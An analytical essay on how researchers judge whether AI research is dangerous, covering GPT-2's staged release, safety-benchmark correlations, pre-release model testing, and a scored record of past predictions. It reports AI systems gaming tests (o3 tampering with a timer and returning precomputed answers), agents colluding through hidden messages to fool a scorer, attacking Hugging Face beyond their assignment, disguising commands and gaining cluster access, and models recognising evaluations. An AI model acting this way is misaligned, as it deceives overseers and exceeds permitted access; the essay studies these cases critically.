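They were responding to the argument over GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in stages because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics of the delay borrowed their reasoning from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. A team at the University of Washington designed a model called Grover to write disinformation, then released the code so that others could learn to detect its output.

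Publishing a software flaw often improves security. The software's maker can usually write a fix within weeks, computers install it automatically, and attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. In other fields the fix is slow, expensive or impossible. A researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Some viruses still have no vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness probably improves security less in AI than in software.

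Their framework compares what publication adds on each side:

- Attackers gain little if they already have the knowledge or could easily discover it, and little if they can't understand or apply it. The people who benefit most are in between, capable enough to use a discovery but not to make it.
- Defenders gain if the publication alerts them to a problem they didn't know about, if more of them then work on it, and if a good defence exists and people can afford to adopt it.

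Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common excuse for publishing, that another group would soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. This is sensible advice for an author, because if everyone used the excuse, everything would be published. But it gives the wrong answer for someone estimating what a published paper changed, since that depends on what other groups would have done without it. Two people may therefore disagree about a paper because one is judging the author's conduct and the other the consequences.

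The framework could in principle apply to a single publication, but it covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out economic benefits and most of what worries alignment researchers about capabilities papers. Ordinary developers, not attackers, would use Hyena to speed up AI, and progress that is too fast can't be patched like a software vulnerability.

### Measuring whether safety research is distinct

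Hendrycks and Mazeika later helped replace part of this reasoning with measurement. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether the benchmarks researchers use to show progress on safety measure anything other than general ability. If a larger model automatically scores better on a safety test, a company can present ordinary capabilities research as safety research, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

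The 2024 paper "Safetywashing" starts with the scores of dozens of language models on twelve capabilities benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. It then uses principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. For models tuned to follow instructions, that combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so the paper uses it as a capabilities score. Finally, it ranks the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer, and calculates how closely the two rankings agree. A correlation of 100% means identical rankings and −100% means that one ranking reverses the other.

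| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | answers questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that a judge prefers | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resists attempts to get round its rules | −31.4% |
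| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capabilities. The safety benchmarks included QuALITY, which researchers had used to study how people could supervise models more capable than themselves.

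Ren and colleagues argue from these results that intuition is a bad guide. For most areas, they list equally plausible arguments for and against the work being distinct from capabilities research, then show that the measurements depend on the benchmark. The clearest example is calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Across the same kind of language models, one standard measure of calibration had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy and another had 20.1%.

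They also explain why some research is wrongly labelled as safety work. People tend to assume that anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher is about safety. Companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe their projects in terms that appeal to funders. The same writers were blunt about whole areas of research, calling alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding machine-learning safety research. This fits the pattern of safety researchers criticising categories in public more readily than individual papers.

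The method tests benchmarks, which is only one step towards judging the papers that use them. A technique could raise a model's TruthfulQA score without making the model more capable, even though the two usually rise together. The low correlations are also imprecise because they come from only 26 instruction-tuned models. A measured correlation of 33% is roughly compatible with a true value anywhere from just below zero to above 60%. And a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues point out.

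The results are most useful for estimating counterfactual effects. If a property improves whenever models get bigger, a paper that improves it has probably only made that improvement happen sooner. If the property gets worse with scale, as resistance to flattery did, work on it is more likely to count as differential progress. This makes one part of the judgment testable, which the impact statements did not, but it leaves out how much a paper speeds up everything else.

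### How often experts agree

Cotra's respondents mostly agreed, but they were judging one proposal that its sponsor liked. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides a better test of whether safety researchers agree about research in general. The study was meant to find out whether AI models could judge safety proposals, so it first had to measure how well people could.

In one study, a Claude model wrote proposals in response to research questions. Experienced researchers read groups of proposals for the same question, scored each from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. After the discussion, agreement rose to 68% when counting only judgements that people felt strongly confident about. Keeping only pairs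 whose scores differed by at least two points left 92 pairs and raised agreement to 77%.

Some of the early disagreement came from simple mistakes, such as one person misreading a proposal. Some was about whether a technique would work, which discussion can't always settle. Even allowing for the mistakes, 53% agreement is low, because the researchers shared a field and a scoring guide and only had to decide which proposal was better. To judge whether a capabilities paper did harm, they would also have to predict how investors and competitors would respond to it. Since they agreed only about half the time on the easier question at first reading, anyone who publishes a quick verdict on a paper should expect about half of their colleagues to disagree.

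There are reasons not to take the figure too literally. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted this was enough to form a considered opinion. Proposals written by the same model for the same question may also be unusually similar. The improvement after discussion suggests that researchers could do better if they talked about papers more, although part of the improvement came from discarding the less confident answers.

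AI models did worse than people. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of the 92 pairs. That is slightly less than two standard deviations above chance, so luck could account for much of the margin. Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models, and two scored near chance and one scored below it ("GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...", November 2026).

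Models do much better when an experiment can show who was right. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts open-ended AI research problems. The model chose the experiments and a separate AI programmer ran them, so that coding skill would not affect the result. Sherburn compared how much computation the models and experts needed to reach the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37.

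These tests differ in too many ways to compare directly. But a model or a person can learn from a failed experiment, while someone who misjudges a safety proposal may never find out. The same is true of someone who misjudges a paper's effect on safety, and according to Millidge, secrecy makes this problem worse. If the gap persists, AI will help people choose capabilities experiments well before it can help them decide which research to avoid.

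### From papers to trained models

Most formal judgements now concern trained models. A developer has to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, and outsiders can test it before that decision. They can repeat the test on the next model and compare the results with a threshold that the developer set in advance. Nobody can test a published architecture this way, because its effects depend on what many groups later build with it. Cotra's survey was an early sign of the change, since 25 of her 30 respondents favoured measurements of trained models of this kind.

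Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 illustrates the procedure. Anthropic has one threshold for models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for models that could help them make new ones. It treated Opus 5.5 as reaching the first but not the second, because the model still had weaknesses that limited how well it could replace scarce experts. Anthropic also looked for a sustained, AI-caused doubling in the pace of its own AI development and did not find one. This estimates acceleration, which Christiano and Oliver could only guess at for ChatGPT. A company can at least observe its own pace over time, though it still has to work out how much of any change AI caused.

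Such tests can change a product. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how an early version with its outer filters switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening meant to stop people obtaining dangerous biological material. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. A comment on a published paper seems very unlikely to have such a quick and definite result.

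Some tests also produce nearly unambiguous answers. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with no deliberate way in and let models with their safeguards disabled attack it. The two Astra models broke in on every run they completed, while an older model never did. A setup error had given the Astra models some extra access, and nobody was defending the network, but people can discuss these limitations and still agree on what the models did.

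Somebody still has to judge where thresholds belong. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra* accepted OpenAI's decision that the model had reached its "High" level for biological risk but not "Critical", though its author admitted to lacking the time and biological expertise to say where "Critical" should begin. Outside testers don't always give a ruling either. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 for ten working days to see whether it would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, but did not try to verify compliance with any of the company's thresholds. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

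A more basic problem, which doesn't arise when judging papers, is that models increasingly recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding, based on Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity, that in 43% of test conversations the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that influence a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. Anthropic gave little indication of how this changed the models' behaviour, so readers can't tell how much to discount the other results.

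Model tests also can't replace judgements of individual papers. A new model combines many techniques, some of them unpublished, and testing the finished system doesn't show how much each one contributed. By the time a model crosses a threshold, the papers behind it may be several years old. The shift to testing models has made formal judgement more reliable, partly because people now judge what to do about the result of research instead of whether the research should have happened.

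### The lattice-cryptography papers

Experts can judge research papers within days under the right conditions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography containing results that an internal Claude model had found. Lattice systems protect secrets with math problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and are meant to withstand quantum computers. One paper described an attack and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems, according to "AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say" (The Record, December 2026).

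The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems with extra structure. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than an exponential. The security of some systems depends on such problems being practically impossible to solve. The attack breaks one of these systems only if it applies to the problem that the system uses and is feasible to run at the sizes used in practice.

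Cryptographers could check both conditions for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US standards for exchanging secret keys and signing documents. In "Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography" (November 2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack broke neither standard. The group expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to cryptography that resists quantum computers. Its assessment came out no later than the day the papers did, which suggests the group had seen the results in advance. On 3 December, NIST, the agency responsible for the standards, wrote in "NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security" that it remained confident in them.

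This was much easier than judging Hyena. The standards have names and fixed specifications, and cryptographers agree on how to measure the cost of an attack. A computer had checked the proofs, so their correctness was not in dispute. Governments and companies also had to know whether to keep using the standards, and NIST's job includes telling them. No comparable standard exists for capabilities papers, because nobody has specified how fast AI can safely advance or how much acceleration a single paper may cause.

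Even so, the cryptographers established only whether two standards still held. They did not need to decide whether publishing the attack made the world safer, which is the kind of judgment alignment researchers avoid. That would have meant estimating who else might have found the attack, how attackers could build on it, and whether the publicity would lead people to adopt better protection sooner. Cryptographers may be no better placed than anyone else to answer those questions.

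In the same week, US security agencies and a group of companies that included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI urged a rapid move to quantum-resistant cryptography. The Record reported in "UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat..." (December 2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the reason was unpublished discoveries unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. Outsiders therefore had nothing to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, told readers to take sensible precautions and postponed a full account until the situation was clearer.

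## What past predictions about dangerous techniques got right and wrong

A claim that a technique will make the world more dangerous is a prediction that people can later compare with what happened. AI companies and alignment researchers have published enough such predictions since 2008 for a rough comparison.

People can score a prediction only if it names a technique, states a harm or benefit, gives a date, and describes an outcome that both sides would recognise. "Hyena is bad for the world" names a technique but gives nothing to check. "By the end of 2026 a leading company will sell a model built mainly on long convolutions, and will credit Hyena" meets most of the conditions, but it tests the paper's influence rather than whether that influence did harm. Hardly any real forecasts about dangerous techniques meet all four conditions, and most lack a date.

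### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. OpenAI published a paper about it but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. It gave no timeline for them. The company called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

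OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. The February version had about 8% of the full model's parameters, the May version about a quarter, and the August version half. The full model followed in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report, explains that the gaps gave people time to study the risks and benefits of each size before the next one came out. OpenAI also gave the larger versions early to selected research partners. When deciding on the May release, it considered how easily people could get coherent text out of each size, how soon others were likely to copy the model, and whether anyone was already misusing it. By August, OpenAI knew of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

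OpenAI's partners found that people could misuse GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of ten, and the full model scored 6.91, against 6.72 for the half-size version and 6.07 for the quarter-size one. OpenAI released the full model partly because it scored only slightly higher than the half-size version. The Middlebury Institute's centre on extremism showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

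In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat and that determined people could build a similar model themselves.

Critics and defenders drew different lessons from OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, and MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) collected several of their views. Some researchers had dismissed the original decision to withhold the full model as a publicity stunt. Vanya Cohen, who had helped recreate the model at Brown University, argued that withholding it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large models are the best tools for recognising their own output. Chip Huyen, an engineer at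 Nvidia, thought the staged release achieved little in this case but might set a useful precedent. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which counted OpenAI among its members, called it "a useful experiment" because it had made researchers discuss how to publish risky work. Jeremy Howard made the case for releasing the model in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), but was not ready to say whether OpenAI should have done so.

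Eckersley and Cohen were judging different predictions. The forecast that people would misuse GPT-2 on a large scale was wrong, as far as anyone could observe, but withholding the model did start a discussion, as hoped. A commentator at CSET, the Washington think tank, called it the most attention-grabbing debate in AI governance that year.

The full release in November is also a crude test of whether the delay had prevented the harm. If the delay had been preventing a large increase in fake news, that increase should have come once anyone could download the model, but nobody seems to have documented one. Looking back on the decision in 2024, OpenAI's former policy director Jack Clark said that someone may have "the right idea about something that will happen in the future" and still have little chance of getting the timing right (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). By 2024,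 training a GPT-2-class model from scratch cost about $20.

People still disagree about how to interpret the staged release of GPT-2. In March 2025 OpenAI published a new account of its approach to safety, and Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, accused it of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Brundage denied that the caution over GPT-2 had depended on a belief that advanced AI would arrive in one sudden jump, and he still thought the staged release had been right.

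OpenAI made a better forecast in the same announcement. It expected performance on tasks such as translation and question answering to keep improving with more computing power and data, and GPT-3 soon confirmed this. Conjecture later argued that GPT-2 had helped set the field on the path of ever-larger language models. If Conjecture is right, OpenAI withheld the less dangerous part of what it had discovered. Its list of malicious uses did not include faster AI progress.

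### Language-model agents

Christiano made a more specific prediction in July 2023, in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He called language-model agents "an unusually safe way to build powerful AI systems", referring to programs such as AutoGPT, which asked a language model to choose each step towards a goal. A person could read each step and would probably approve of it, and he thought even the models of 2023 would avoid a sub-plan that people found unacceptable. Nobody had to turn the goal into a number for the agent to maximise. He therefore thought agents might reach human-level usefulness before any serious reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a method the designers did not intend.

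The prediction gives an order of events instead of a date. People can still score it if they agree on what counts as "human-level usefulness" and "serious".

Two years later, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported agents that cheated on programming tasks. In one task, OpenAI's o3 model had to write a fast program. It found and returned the answer that the scoring system had already calculated, and interfered with the timer so that its program seemed to take almost no time. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one set of tasks and about 30% on another, where the model could see the scoring code. On one task, o3 cheated in every run.

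The model often knew what it was doing. METR took one of o3's cheating plans and asked the model ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and all ten answers were no. On some other tasks, though, o3 reliably thought its cheating was what the user wanted. Telling it to behave made little difference:

| Instruction added to one task | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat, out of 20 |
|---|---|
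| none | 16 |
| use only methods the designer probably intended | 19 |
| do not cheat | 16 |
| do not reward hack | 14 |
| the result will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 14 |

Each row has 20 runs, so the differences between rows may be due to chance. METR considered the cheating itself fairly harmless because it was easy to spot and the agents described it openly.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work separately, and many had impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave each other messages and used it to organise joint attempts to fool the automated scorer. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scorer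 worked, although they recognised that this was outside their assignment.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. It did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traced part of the behaviour to training. OpenAI reviewed the records and found that complex forms of cheating had become more frequent during one training run, which had rewarded some of them. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198.

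If METR's 2025 findings count as serious reward hacking, the prediction failed, because agents were then still far from replacing skilled people in most work. If only the 2026 attack counts, the predicted order of events is less clearly wrong, because agents were by then doing a good deal of professional programming. The harsher reading is fairer, since Christiano expected agents to be safe because they would reject steps that people found unacceptable, and o3 knowingly took such steps against instructions.

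Christiano had also limited his claim to agents that people assemble from readable parts. He wrote that progress on those agents was at best marginally relevant to systems that developers train end to end, where training adjusts the whole system towards a final result. Companies later trained their models by reinforcement learning on long tasks with automatic scores, which gave the models the kind of measurable target he had wanted to avoid. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a benchmark whose creator associates this stage of training with more cheating. Christiano's argument about assembled agents could therefore still be true, but the leading companies did not stay with that kind of system.

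Whether more capable models cheat more is also unsettled. Rogero found two studies in which they generally cheat more, with exceptions for GPT models in one and Claude models in the other, and a third in which they cheat less. The question is hard to settle partly because a model may stop cheating on a task because it can now solve it, then start again on a harder one.

Christiano's claim that people could read what agents were doing proved more accurate. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 records that included the agents' chains of thought, which showed why individual agents had joined the attack. But readable reasoning had not helped earlier, when nobody connected the evidence. An OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity in late May, and the people who handled a related outage in July did not know what it meant.

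The records were not perfectly reliable either, because agents had learned to run one command while appearing to run another. METR found this in roughly 7% of the records, always on a small scale. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and were mostly trying to deceive the scorer. Models are also slowly becoming less dependent on written reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found that the length of tasks models can complete without it has doubled about once a year.

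Events in 2026 made another of Christiano's arguments look stronger. He wanted evaluators to publish what models could do, partly because a developer might wrongly assume that a system can't find a way to undermine human control. He also gave "an AI system taking over a datacenter" as an example of a major warning shot. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

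### Interpretability

In April 2023, Soares guessed in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that interpretability research was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. He expected that if the research ever succeeded enough to matter for safety, researchers would find serious capabilities improvements first.

His guess about the near future seems to have been right. A commenter under his post knew of only two papers in which interpretability had led to better language models. Both came from the same laboratory within a few months, which matches H3 and Hyena. Another commenter knew of no record of interpretability leading to any improvements. In the 2024 discussion of Tamsin Leake's plea for secrecy, one researcher thought interpretability researchers might have published too readily, but said that little had come of it. He or she also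 believed that very few capabilities insights, if any, had come from alignment work.

H3's influence lasted longer than that remark suggests. In December 2023, Albert Gu and Tri Dao published Mamba, an efficient architecture that built on H3, and their tests again included a puzzle about induction heads. The following year, AI21 Labs combined Mamba with attention in a language model called Jamba. Interpretability deserves only a small share of the credit, since Mamba drew mainly on earlier work on long sequences, and its inventors might well have thought of a similar puzzle themselves.

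Soares's longer-term prediction has no date, and its condition has not been met, because researchers still can't explain most of what happens inside a large model. By 2025, Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had given up hope of completely reverse-engineering models. The uneventful years since 2023 don't prove that the fear was foolish, because it was about what would happen if the research succeeded, and it hasn't yet.

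One commenter gave a reason to expect more trouble later. Most improvements to neural networks had come from trial and error, which would become more expensive as models did, so capabilities researchers might turn to interpretability for ideas. Companies now spend far more on each model than in 2023, so the prediction should be testable, but a company that found a useful idea this way would have commercial reasons not to disclose it.

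### Early expectations about dangerous routes

Long before large language models existed, Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote about which ways of building advanced AI would be most dangerous.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky considered neural networks a poor basis for safe AI because they were opaque, hard to make less so, and developed by people who had not been thinking about long-term safety. He wanted designs that would provably keep the same goals while they improved themselves. He named a technique and a defect but gave no date. Companies have since built the most powerful AI systems out of neural networks, and those systems are still largely opaque. People still disagree about whether this makes a catastrophe likely.

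Yudkowsky was less accurate about how progress would look from outside. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008, he argued that a single project might improve its own AI so quickly that it left the rest of the world far behind. So far, several companies have stayed within months of each other while spending billions of dollars, and the public has watched their systems improve over years. He could still be right about a later stage, since AI now does part of AI research. In his 2008 chapter, he also did not anticipate that an opaque network might learn what people mean from what they had written, or that it might write out its reasoning in plain language.

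In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared several routes to superintelligence, including whole brain emulation, which would copy a particular human brain into software. He worried that research on emulation might instead produce poorly understood AI loosely based on the brain, and thought this might be especially unsafe. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so the comparison is still hypothetical. He also discussed "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions and are easier to contain than ones that act in the world. Companies did start by selling systems that answered questions, but then connected the same models to the internet and gave them tools because customers wanted work done.

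Bostrom's most successful prediction was that an advanced AI might understand what its designers had meant and still pursue the goal they had actually given it. Something close to this appears in o3's answers to METR's ten questions, and in the behaviour of the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face after noting that it was probably unauthorised. But Bostrom was thinking of a system with a fixed final goal, and nobody has shown that these models have one.

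In a footnote to his 2023 post, Christiano assessed some of his early expectations. In 2016 he had described models that learn from human feedback and solve harder problems by breaking them into parts and reasoning step by step, which is a fair description of what companies later built. He admitted to "feeling proud of my picture holding up well", though he chose which of his old predictions to assess.

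### Why the record settles less than it seems to

When nothing bad happens after a warning, the warning may have been wrong, or people may have listened to it. In 2026, for example, Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because the model had found thousands of security flaws in operating systems and browsers. The Decoder compared the decision with GPT-2 and judged that this time there was real evidence of danger. Two months later Anthropic released Mythos to paying customers with added safeguards. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noted that the world had not ended and took this as a sign that the panic had been unjustified. But the two-month delay and the safeguards might be why nothing happened. Finding out would require knowing what attackers would have done with the unrestricted model in the first week.

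The GPT-2 delay is easier to judge because OpenAI eventually released the same model without restrictions. Most techniques can't be tested this way. Nobody can observe what would have happened after 2023 without Hyena or without published interpretability research, so even a precise prediction about a paper's counterfactual effect can't be checked directly.

Predictions of a small chance of large harm are especially hard to score. Suppose interpretability has a 5% chance each year of giving capabilities researchers a major advance. The chance of three years passing without such an advance would be 0.95³, or about 86%, compared with 100% if there were no risk. Three years without one would therefore be only slight evidence against the 5% estimate. They would be strong evidence against an estimate of 50% a year, which would make such a run only 12.5% likely.

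Some warnings also describe dangers that would show no unusual signs at first. Bostrom's book describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak because it expects to gain by waiting. Good behaviour today fits this prediction and the belief that the AI is safe equally well, so people can judge the prediction only after it has come true, or if they learn to read a model's aims directly.

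The sample of past predictions is also badly skewed. People remember GPT-2 because OpenAI is famous and its fears about the model looked exaggerated. When researchers in 2019 kept quiet about an obscure paper to avoid advertising it, they left no public record of whether they were right. If private warnings are mostly about less obvious dangers than public ones, the public record could be a poor guide to researchers' judgement.

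### Whether a mixed record justifies silence

Mistaken warnings arguably do harm. A false alarm makes later warnings less credible, and people were still bringing up GPT-2 seven years later when Anthropic held back Mythos. If forecasters do little better than chance, their warnings mostly draw attention to the techniques they name.

The record of past predictions is too small to show that researchers do little better than chance at judging which techniques are dangerous. It takes about 100 predictions with clear outcomes to distinguish someone who is right 60% of the time from someone tossing a coin. There are perhaps a dozen well-known predictions about dangerous techniques, and most have no date by which they should come true. The record would stay this small if researchers stopped making predictions.

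Forecasters can also reduce the penalty for being wrong by giving probabilities. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, which averages 0.16 if such events happen 80% of the time. Answering 50% always scores 0.25, so an uncertain forecaster who knows a little still does better than one who refuses to commit. OpenAI gave no probability that people would misuse GPT-2, and Christiano gave none for his prediction about agents, so nobody can tell how surprised either should have been.

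Christiano's post is still useful because he stated his premises publicly, so readers can check them against what happened. The premise about unacceptable sub-plans failed, companies abandoned the design he was describing, and his reasons for publishing evaluations held up. If the post had been confidential, only its few readers could have learned from it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closer to a forecast that people can score. METR examined agents inside four AI companies and judged that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It judged that they could not yet make one very hard to stop, but expected this to change substantially in the coming months and planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. The July incident fits that forecast fairly well. OpenAI had launched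 the agents itself, so they were not a rogue deployment from the start, but for days it did not know what they were doing.

METR was forecasting how trained models would behave, and it could test those models again. Predictions about individual papers would be harder to write and slower to score, and researchers who fear drawing attention to an obscure paper could keep their predictions sealed until later. That fear is weak for a widely read paper, where the mixed record of past predictions is a better reason to attach a probability and a date than to say nothing. The table shows how the main predictions turned out, as far as the evidence allows.

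| Prediction | Outcome so far | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008: neural networks are opaque and a poor basis for safe AI | the most powerful systems are neural networks and largely opaque | whether opacity will lead to catastrophe |
| Yudkowsky, 2008: one project may suddenly leave the world behind | several companies have stayed close together | AI that speeds up AI research could still change this |
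| Bostrom, 2014: AI may understand what people meant and disregard it | METR found o3 knowingly cheating in 2025 | whether models have lasting goals |
| OpenAI, 2019: people may use GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation and spam | no strong evidence of misuse after nine months | misuse that nobody detected |
| Christiano, 2023: agents may become as useful as people before serious reward hacking | knowing, repeated cheating by mid-2025 and a large attack in 2026 | what counts as "serious", and how agents of the kind he meant would have behaved |
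| Soares, 2023: successful interpretability will advance capabilities before it makes AI safe | a few efficient architectures borrowed from it | the field has not yet succeeded, and companies may hide what they use |
| METR, 2026: rogue deployments will become harder to stop within months | OpenAI's agents acted unnoticed for days in July | whether the incident counts as a rogue deployment |

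## A case where researchers did object: reasoning that people cannot read

METR could explain much of the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI's agents had written out their reasoning in English. Some capabilities researchers want models to reason in internal numbers instead, which they call latent reasoning. Alignment researchers have publicly urged AI companies not to adopt it. They hesitated much less over this than over most capabilities research, even though the best-known paper on latent reasoning reported mixed results on a small, old model.

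### How Coconut works

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) described a method developed at Meta called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought".

An ordinary language model turns each token of its text into a list of numbers and passes the lists through its layers. The last layer produces a new list, the hidden state *h*. The model multiplies *h* by a matrix *W* to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

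probabilities for the next token = softmax(*Wh*)

The model picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. A chain of thought is a long series of these choices.

In Coconut's latent mode, the model skips the choice and uses *h* directly as the next input, where the numbers for a token would normally go. This produces another hidden state, which the model feeds back in the same way. After a fixed number of these "continuous thoughts", it returns to writing words.

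A hidden state can carry far more information than a token. GPT-2, the model used in all of Hao and colleagues' experiments, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each token conveys at most 16 bits. The hidden state of its smallest version has 768 numbers. "Neuralese" is a common nickname for such internal representations. *Reflections on Neuralese*, a LessWrong post from early 2025, makes a similar comparison but expresses doubt that real models can use all of the extra capacity.

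The model has to learn latent reasoning in stages:

1. It trains on problems with full written solutions.
2. The researchers delete the first written step of each solution and put one or two continuous thoughts in its place. The model learns to predict the remaining steps and the answer.
3. They delete the next step, and continue until only continuous thoughts and the answer remain.

Training rewards a continuous thought only for helping the model predict what comes next, not for preserving the meaning of the sentence it replaces, so the thought may represent something that nobody would have written. Hao and colleagues considered this an advantage. They thought a model should ideally reason without the constraints of language and translate its findings into words only when necessary.

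### What it achieved

The table shows how often GPT-2 answered correctly after different kinds of training.

| Method | School maths (GSM8k) | Simple logic (ProntoQA) | Logic that needs search (ProsQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's training stages without continuous thoughts | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |

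Coconut took less computation than written reasoning, using about 8 tokens or continuous thoughts per maths problem instead of 25 tokens, but it got about nine percentage points fewer problems right. Its main success was on ProsQA, a test that Hao and colleagues had devised themselves. Even there, a model that went through the same training stages without any continuous thoughts did almost as well, so most of the gain seems to have come from the training stages. The continuous thoughts clearly mattered in maths, where removing them lowered the score by more than 12 points. Coconut also depended on the staged training, and scored only 14.4% in maths without it.

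Hao and colleagues also found signs that a continuous thought can hold several possible next steps at once. They interrupted the model partway through a ProsQA problem, made it continue in words, and recorded the probability it gave to each step. In one example, the model slightly favoured one branch after its first thought, then gave a step in a different branch a probability of 87% after its second. A model that reasons in words tends to commit to one branch early and get stuck.

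### The objection

Caleb Biddulph objected to Coconut on LessWrong in January 2025, about a month after the paper came out. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length, reasoned in English, and Biddulph thought this would be very useful for overseeing AI as long as the text reflected how the model really reached its answers. He knew that it might not, and hoped other research would help guarantee that it did.

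He then argued that Coconut would take this away, because people would get an inscrutable list of numbers instead of a sentence. He granted that Coconut was not the worst possible design. It learns from human solutions, which might keep its reasoning fairly human, and researchers can make it switch to English partway through. But it might reason quite differently in English than in numbers, and a deceptive model could make the English part look harmless.

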